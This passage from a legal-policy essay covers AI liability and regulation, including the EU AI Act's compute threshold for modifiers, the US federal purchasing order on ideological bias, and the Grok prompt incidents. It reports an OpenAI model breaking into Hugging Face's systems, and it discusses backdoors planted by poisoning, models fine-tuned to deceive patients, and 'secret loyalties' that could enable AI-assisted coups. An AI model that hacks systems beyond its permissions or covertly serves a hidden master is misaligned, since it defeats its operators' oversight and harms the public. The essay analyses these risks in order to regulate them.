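AB 316 does not create strict liability, and its effect depends on the type of claim. If the patient sues over a defective product, the developer in the unknown-flaw version has few defenses left, because AB 316 bars it from arguing that the model came up with the advice by itself. If she sues for negligence, the developer can still use much the same facts to argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the model to give that advice.

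Singhal defends the ban by arguing that when people say a model "went rogue", they mean it broke a limit that other people had set, in a situation those people had not foreseen. He traces a model's judgement to the people who wrote its data, ranked its answers, drafted its principles and set the thresholds for its safeguards. He thinks only people and institutions can answer for the result, and that each should do so according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. This standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

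### When a modifier becomes a provider under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, companies have duties before anybody is hurt. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. According to Kierans and colleagues, if the provider used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, the model is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in the "systemic risk" class. Providers of such models must also assess and reduce the risks, test their models adversarially and report serious incidents.

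Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It chose computation as an indicator of such a change, so the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification, unless the model has systemic risk.

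A standard approximation shows how high this threshold is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures are:

- Original training on 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- One third of that: 2.1 × 10²⁴
- Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸

The fine-tuning is about 1.7 million times too small to meet the threshold. The modifier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to meet it, which is more text than most companies could obtain.

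Three million tokens is still enough for narrow training. That is 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, as many examples as Betley's team used to make GPT-4o write insecure code. The promotion developer's dialogues would need far fewer tokens. A poisoner would too, since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. A modifier could train a model to deceive every patient it talks to while staying far below the threshold.

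Under the guidelines, modifiers who cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original developer used can instead use a threshold of one third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or one third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The fine-tuning in the example used about 1/26,000 of even the lower threshold.

The Commission still has good reasons for using a test of size. One is that there are too many modifiers for any regulator to read all their datasets and decide what each one was for. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the website Hugging Face hosts over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and that Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Another reason is that a modifier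 can calculate its own computation in advance and know whether the rule applies to it. Under a rule about "unacceptable risk", thousands of small companies would have to guess.

Another reason is that the duties would do little for safety if they applied to a clinic that had fine-tuned a chatbot on 300 dialogues. The clinic would have to write a copyright policy and a summary of training content, which show other businesses what they are building on. The Directive already makes the clinic pay if the chatbot injures someone, and sellers of medical software must follow separate safety rules.

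But computation is a poor measure even of significant changes in capability, which the Commission wanted to capture. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised test scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training computation. A modifier could therefore improve a model considerably and stay far below the one-third threshold. The threshold also rises with the size of the original, so people who modify the most powerful models can use the most computation without reaching it.

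Williams and colleagues suggest combining specific criteria, such as computation, with general ones about risk. They also expect regulators will need to make original developers reduce the risks of modification, for example by restricting what customers can change. This second approach seems more promising for catching narrow training on a commercial service, because the company running the service can see the training data. It does little about weights that anyone can download.

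### Objective standards for AI

Several writers would extend rules like these to areas of law that still depend on intent. The best-known case for this is *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin. Many laws, including parts of defamation, copyright and criminal law, make liability depend on a state of mind. Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI systems do not have intentions in the way people do, so a company could reduce its legal risk by replacing an employee with a program.

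They propose judging the program's behaviour by objective standards and holding the people who design, deploy and use it responsible for meeting them. The standard might be reasonable care, strict liability, or a presumption that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Courts have long used that presumption when they cannot directly observe what a defendant intended.

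This would have removed much of the difficulty in Walters's case, although the Constitution would still require public figures to prove actual malice. A court also cannot infer from the program's lack of intentions that the developer had none. In the promotion version, a contract and several hundred dialogues record an ordinary human intention. An objective standard works well as a minimum that every developer must meet, but meeting it should not excuse a developer that planted a lie.

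### Liability without fault

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on an AI safety forum, makes the more drastic proposal that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for its actions as if they were their own, under both criminal and civil law. The post was a response to news that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and under its proposal the law would treat OpenAI as the hacker.

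Despite its name, the proposal still involves intent. If a crime requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. Ayres and Balkin would say that this question makes no sense for current systems. Even if it does, the AI's intent would be hard to prove, because models' accounts of themselves have been unreliable in experiments.

Other users of the forum objected mainly to the criminal part. One compared it to a dog bite, where the owner should pay for the stitches but nobody thinks the law should treat her as if she had bitten the victim on purpose. The author replied that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. Another user pointed out that American authorities rarely prosecute a company for a single crime by a junior employee, so the comparison does not support the proposal. Individuals who run their own models could also avoid prison by setting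 up a company to run them.

The civil version is much easier to defend, partly because, as a commenter noted, it does not punish a company for looking for problems. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the injury whether or not its tests revealed the flaw, so it may as well find the flaw first. That answers most of the objection about repair that Henderson and colleagues raised in defamation law.

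The main drawback of strict liability for every failure is excessive caution. A developer earns little when its chatbot talks thousands of people out of suicide, but could lose millions if it fails a single user. The developer might therefore have the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, which would bring back the flat refusals that OpenAI's earlier guidelines called for. Geistfeld's point about the cost of insurance also applies here.

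Legislators could limit the cost with a cap, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1957. Kierans and colleagues note that the American cap is tied to the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not reduce the harm an accident could cause. They also point out that nuclear operators remain liable for damage by third parties if security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to be similarly responsible for misuse of their systems.

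It is also doubtful that the deployer is always the right party to pay. The post would put responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. A pharmacy chain can check a chatbot's recommendations, but it cannot find a backdoor that the developer planted. The chain would have to pay the patient and then sue the developer to recover the money, and the court in that second case would again have to determine who had trained the model to do what.

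### Shifting the burden of proof

In November 2026, Singhal proposed letting developers choose whether to register their training practices with a public authority. A developer that registered would be judged against a recognised standard. One that kept its practices secret would be accountable for every reported effect of its model, unless it could show that the model did not cause the harm. He accepts that this would slow development.

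This is attractive because the burden falls on the party that has the training data and the test results. The company that runs a chatbot usually also has a record of the conversation, so if she invented the recommendation, the company could easily prove it.

Other harms would be much harder to disprove. Suicide usually has many causes, and a developer could rarely show that months of conversations had played no part. If the developer had released the model's weights, it might have no record of the conversation. Anyone could then report a harm and rely on the company being unable to disprove it. A company that kept secrets for ordinary commercial reasons would be as exposed as one that hid several hundred dialogues about a painkiller, although it could avoid this by registering.

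Californian and European law already contain milder versions of the idea. In California, the manufacturer has to justify its design only after the plaintiff has proved that the design caused her injury. Under the Directive, courts presume against the manufacturer only if it has failed in some way, such as by refusing to disclose evidence, or if the claim is already likely. Singhal's proposal would be fairer if it too shifted the burden only after the patient had produced the conversation and her medical records.

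## Undisclosed aims: the US federal purchasing rule, Grok and hidden loyalties

Singhal's register would penalize developers for keeping their training practices secret. The US government's rule for buying AI already includes a narrower version of that idea. On one reading, a developer may sell the government a language model with a deliberate political slant, as long as the model's users can find out about the slant.

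### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

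The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...".

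A developer therefore breaks the intent clause only if it acted on purpose and kept the judgments from users. A Marxist critique of the budget doesn't break the clause if the user asked for one. A developer that trained its model to favour free trade could comply by disclosing this, because the order tells budget officials to accept disclosure of a system prompt, specification or test results. In *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" and is "pretty light touch".

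Chilson's reading fits the intent clause better than the rest of the principle. The ban on manipulating answers has no exception for disclosure, so an openly progressive model could satisfy the intent clause and still violate the ban.

It is also unclear who the "end user" is. If an agency puts a chatbot on its website, the vendor might send the system prompt to the agency's purchasing office, and the citizen who asks the chatbot about her benefits would never see it.

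The intent clause is hard to apply to the order's first example of the problem, in which a major AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The model was Google's Gemini, which drew a black George Washington and racially diverse Nazis, as *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order could reshape how US tech companies train* recounts. Google explained in February 2024 that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. In the terms used earlier, variety was part of b, the behaviour the trainer wanted, and the diverse Nazis were in δ, the behaviour that resulted. The clause might cover Google's undisclosed preference for variety, if that counts as an ideological judgment, but it would not cover the pictures that caused the outcry, because nobody at Google had intended them.

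### What agencies must and may request

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, explained how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must request four things from anyone who wants to sell them a language model:

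- the policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a model, system or data card, which is the developer's own summary of matters such as training, risks and test scores
- guides and other resources for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

If an agency thinks it needs more, it may also ask about:

- steps in pretraining or later training that affect how factual the model is
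- system prompts, content filters and adversarial testing
- training that took place outside the United States, and in which country
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government
- the vendor's tests for bias and their results
- fine-tuning, prompts or filters added by a vendor that did not develop the model.

Almost everything that would help an investigator establish intent or specificity is on the optional list. A developer that had secretly fine-tuned its model on several hundred partisan dialogues could supply all four compulsory items without disclosing the fine-tuning. An agency that requested everything on the optional list could at least force the developer to either disclose it or lie. But OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as weights, so they would often have to trust the developer's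 answers.

The disclosure item on other governments would cover the political training that Chinese law requires. Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, reads it as covering the rules of American states too. A vendor might then have to report that it had adjusted a model to comply with a state law against discrimination. Such a report would show that the developer had a reason to change the model, but not that the change was partisan.

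Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) says that the memorandum reads more like ordinary guidance for high-risk contracts than like the order, and that it uses the word "woke" only when citing the order's title. The memorandum has two large gaps. Agencies need not apply it to national security systems, although OMB encourages them to. They also need not apply it to models obtained under a free open-source licence, although they should check those models before use. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise, while the order has no expiry date.

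### Ending the contract

A vendor that violates the principles gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If it fails to do so, the agency can terminate the contract and charge it the cost of removing the model. The order gives outsiders no right to sue, so a citizen misled by a slanted chatbot would have to rely on ordinary law.

OMB also tells agencies to label the requirements "material to eligibility and payment". OMB's stated purpose is to support contract termination, but the label could also matter under the False Claims Act. Under that statute, a contractor that knowingly submits a materially false claim for payment is liable for three times the government's loss. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. A vendor that certified its model as neutral while hiding its partisan fine-tuning would be at serious risk of liability, whereas a vendor that had tested honestly and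 missed a bias would not. Intent would then affect how much the vendor owed, as it does with punitive damages.

### From the order to the contracts

On 8 May 2026, two months after OMB's deadline for updating purchasing policies, the Department of Energy told its purchasing staff to use a new clause, set out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The clause defines neutrality mainly by what the model does. By default, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for bias and, at its own expense, correct any systematic bias the government finds. If it doesn't do so in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions or terminate the contract. Contractors that build on someone else's model must explain their fine-tuning on request. The clause does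 not yet cover the contracts under which companies and universities run the department's laboratories.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, instead proposed a stricter rule. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), kept the ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments but left out the exception for judgments that users could discover. A developer that intentionally built a political slant into its model would have violated the draft even if it had fully published that slant. GSA also wanted contractors to document known commercial biases, including advertising and endorsements. The order seems to miss hidden aims of this kind, since a paid preference for a brand of painkiller, for example, is hardly "partisan or ideological".

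In March, GSA asked contractors only for "commercial efforts to ensure" that a model complied. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, point out that the June draft dropped this qualification and required contractors to "ensure" compliance. GSA would also have been able to test models without notice, and would have had to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as the reason for acting against the contractor.

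Companies that sell other developers' models protested. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which supplies software to many agencies, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control. An association of contractors said that its members cannot guarantee the neutrality of a model they merely operate. Their complaint is persuasive where the rule depends on intent, because a reseller did not choose the training and often cannot find out who did. It is weaker where the contract promises a result, because a supplier who makes that promise has to keep it even when using someone else's product.

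GSA backed down at the end of September. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause, effective from 19 October, no longer bans embedding partisan judgments. The contractor must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity. The clause also caps liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so the wording may change again.

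The order still requires agencies to include the principles in their contracts, but the standard clause from the government's main purchasing agency now contains very little of the second principle. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and told Will (2026, *'Hallelujah'*) that it reflected how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually".

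### Bias that nobody intended

Critics had objected from the start that nobody knew what neutrality meant. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* calls the order's ideological filter "largely undefined". R Street Institute's *Trump's woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem* accepts neutrality as an aspiration but doubts that it translates into policies the government can easily enforce. The difficulty remains in GSA's final clause, which still lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that this could mean very different things to different people. She worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological.

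A second weakness of the intent clause is that it does not cover unintended slant. If a model leans to the left because its pretraining data contain more left-leaning text, no developer intentionally encoded that slant, but it might affect far more answers than one employee's partisan dialogues would.

The first principle, truth-seeking, has no intent requirement, so it covers some of this. A model that gives a false crime rate violates it whether the developer planted the number or the model learned it from an unreliable website. The principle also covers "analysis" and "objectivity", which arguably include a summary whose facts are all correct but all favour one party. It helps much less when the dispute is about values. If a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise, an answer can get every figure right and begin with either the worker or the employer, and no fact settles which order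 is neutral.

The Energy Department's test of default behaviour would reach that kind of slant. Its clause mentions "prompt pairs", in which a tester asks the same question twice and changes only the political side. If s is a score for how favourable each answer is, the average gap over N pairs is

D = (1/N) Σ [s(Aᵢ) − s(Bᵢ)]

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the answers about the two sides. A D far from zero shows that the model treats the sides differently, and the tester needs no access to the training data. But the two sides' records may really differ. If the pairs ask about corruption and one party has had more politicians convicted, a truthful model should produce a gap. A clause that protects "any viewpoint" would, taken literally, also protect the view that vaccines cause autism. The department's two principles conflict on such questions, and truth-seeking ought to win.

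A rule about default behaviour could also lead developers to train for the government's test, because lowering D may require fine-tuning the model narrowly on political questions. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist and former US science envoy for AI, fears that companies will rework their training data to follow the party line, according to *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order could reshape how US tech companies train*. That would be a deliberate political aim of the kind the intent clause was supposed to expose, but the official best placed to object would have requested it.

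### An employee edits Grok's prompt

Ten weeks before the order, a nearly perfect example of a hidden partisan instruction appeared in Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3.15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process.

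No one had trained Grok to do this, but the instruction was as specific as any dataset in the painkiller example. The order would also have covered it, because the intent clause forbids encoding judgments into a model's *outputs* and does not specify a method. GSA's June draft explicitly covered "training data selection, fine-tuning", system prompts and other methods, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

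Suppose an agency had been using the same bot under a contract with the order's terms. xAI would say that it had intended nothing and that a rogue employee had broken its rules. That defence is weak in American criminal law. Since 1909 the Supreme Court has allowed courts to attribute an employee's crime to the company if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. A company policy against the act is not necessarily a defence. Editing the prompt might well have been within this employee's job, but it is harder to say whether the employee meant to benefit xAI or only to promote personal political views.

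Other rules depend on what senior people did or knew. Under California's rule on punitive damages, for example, the employee's intent would not count as xAI's unless a senior person had approved the change or knowingly tolerated such behaviour.

Both approaches leave out the company's controls. In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. By May the company therefore knew that one person could quietly give its chatbot a political instruction. Under a British offence that took effect in September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Under a similar rule for hidden instructions, xAI's liability would depend on whether it had restricted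 who could edit the prompt after February, and nobody would have to decide what a company "wants".

The employee's intent should be enough to justify ending a contract. The agency did not get the neutral tool it had paid for, and it cannot be expected to investigate xAI's staff before switching the tool off. Triple damages or punishment should require something worse, such as a manager's approval or a failure to act after a clear warning.

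### Grok in July

After the May incident xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. In early July it added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted other antisemitic material. xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction.

In its apology four days later, xAI instead blamed an update that had made the bot use old instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by experimenting with the instructions, and that the underlying model was not the cause.

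If that account is right, nobody at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. The company wanted a blunt and engaging bot, and antisemitism was a side effect. The side effect was far more foreseeable than the one in the Gemini case, because a bot that copies the tone of posts on X will sometimes copy extremists, and an instruction to offend a group of people makes that more likely. A few dozen hostile test posts would probably have revealed the problem, so negligence is a more natural charge than intent.

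The relevant knowledge may also have been split among the company's employees. One engineer might know that the old instructions exist, while another knows which version the bot is about to load. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury treat the combined knowledge of a bank's employees as the bank's own. In 2010 another appeals court refused to do that under the False Claims Act. The second court had the better rule for a law about knowing falsehood, because a company isn't lying if none of its employees knows enough to see that its statement is false. The split can still be evidence that the company was careless in failing to bring the information together.

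Disclosure would have helped little. Publishing an instruction to be politically incorrect might satisfy the intent clause, since any user could read it, but the posts would have been just as vile. And if the published prompt lacked the reactivated instructions, readers were studying the wrong prompt. A disclosure rule needs a way to check that the disclosed prompt is the one in use, such as a complete change log that the customer can inspect. GSA's final clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time without proving what anyone intended.

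### Prompts and weights

An employee who writes a partisan instruction for a model and one who fine-tunes the same response into its weights have the same intent, and the model may produce the same sentence in both cases. If only one method counted as a wrong, wrongdoers could use the other. The choice of method affects how the act can be proved and how the model can be repaired.

A prompt is easier to investigate than training data. xAI could try the bot with different instructions and see which ones mattered. To do the same with a training example, a developer would have to retrain the model or estimate the effect of retraining. A prompt is also easier to remove. A trained habit can persist in later models, as OpenAI's goblins did.

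But one person can change a prompt quickly, and the change can reach every user at once. Fine-tuning usually takes longer and leaves a dataset, a computing bill and a new version of the model for others to test. Someone who fine-tunes a model has had more chances to reconsider, so blaming a moment's bad judgment is less believable. The ease of editing a prompt is mainly a reason to blame a company that doesn't safeguard its prompts.

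Publishing a training dataset may not reveal the developer's aim the way publishing a prompt does. The answers that produced a Hitler persona, for example, looked harmless. Developers should therefore have to disclose what they were trying to achieve in training and what they measured, along with the data.

### Secret loyalties

Soon after the July incident, users of a new model, Grok 4, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. xAI explained that the model had no opinions of its own, so it reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk thought. xAI then changed the prompt. Users could see the searches, and according to xAI, nobody had asked for them. The behavior would have been a secret loyalty if someone had built it in deliberately and concealed it.

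Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) popularised the term "secret loyalties" in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while covertly advancing the interests of someone else, such as the developer's chief executive, a head of state, a foreign government or a single engineer. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot. If AI systems take over much of the work of armies and governments, a conspirator might need only those systems. Davidson and colleagues describe how a loyalty could spread. A chief executive could have AI researchers build it into the next generation of models, which would then build it into their successors and eventually into military systems.

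None of this has happened, as far as anyone knows, and a loyalty that works across many situations would be much harder to instil than gibberish after a trigger phrase. The proposal still helps in thinking about specificity. A backdoor usually pairs a cue with a particular response, so an investigator can look for both in the training data, but a loyal model would pick whatever response helped its master. If it advised a minister to appoint the wrong general, the training data might contain nothing about generals. The training would then not be very specific to that advice, even though the advice was the kind of result the trainer had hoped for. Leaving the details to the model should not excuse the trainer, so in such a case it makes more sense to compare the training with the trainer's aim than with the output.

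The federal rule would not reliably catch him either. Loyalty to a person is not obviously a "partisan or ideological" judgment, and OMB's memorandum exempts national security systems, where such a loyalty would be most dangerous.

### Bans, audits and records

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers adopt rules against using AI to help with coups, in both their terms of use and their specifications for model behavior, and that governments require them to do so. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a rule of this type, under which Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic. Such a refusal could stop an executive who only gives the model orders, but it protects less against one who controls the training, since he can train the model not to refuse.

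A legal ban on secret loyalties would face the problem that nobody may notice a violation. In the simplest model of deterrence, a penalty F deters a rational offender only if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that he is caught and punished, and G is what he expects to gain. If p is 5%, the penalty must exceed 20 times the gain. That may be feasible for a company that wants its chatbot to praise its products. It is hopeless for someone who expects to control a country, and who would also control the courts if he succeeded. For him the law has to raise p, and early.

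One way is to reward informers. The False Claims Act already lets a person with inside knowledge sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered, so an engineer who knew that her employer had sold an agency a secretly loyal model might have a strong incentive to report it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some staff who report dangers, but mainly catastrophic ones, such as incidents that could kill or injure more than 50 people. It probably wouldn't protect someone who reported that a model quietly favoured the political candidate its maker supported. Informers also become scarcer as AI does more of the training, which is part of what worries Davidson and colleagues.

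They propose audits that test the model, inspect its training data and review how the developer trained it. The experiments on hidden behaviour showed that testing alone misses a great deal. It also produces false alarms, which matter more the rarer loyalties are. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a secret loyalty, and an audit detects 60% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest models. Among 100,000 models:

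- Loyal models flagged: 100 × 0.6 = 60
- Honest models flagged: 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995
- Share of flagged models that are really loyal: 60 ÷ 5,055 ≈ 1.2%

These figures are invented, but no plausible figures would justify punishing a developer based on a test result. If a test flags a model, the auditor should instead have the right to see the datasets, the reward definitions and the messages about them. A law could enforce that right without proof of any loyalty by barring government agencies from using the model until the developer cooperates.

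The auditor's independence matters as much as its tools. If a model is secretly loyal to the head of the government, his own officials cannot be the only ones who inspect it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

Record-keeping is the easiest of the three to enforce. A developer would log who changed the data, reward or prompt, who approved it and which version resulted, and at least two people would have to approve each change. An inspector can check such a log without understanding the model's weights. The company should not be able to alter the log afterwards, so an outside body could hold a copy. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 offers a precedent. It requires companies listed in the United States to keep accurate books, and regulators can act over false entries without proving bribery. A missing entry in a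 training log could likewise be a violation, whether it concealed a loyalty or mere carelessness. A conspirator would then have to corrupt the log as well as the model.

Davidson and colleagues treat AI that is openly loyal to one person as a separate danger from secret loyalty, and disclosure does not prevent it. A president who announced that the army's drones would obey only him would not violate a rule against hidden aims. Stopping him would require a law about whom military AI may serve, and people still able to enforce it.
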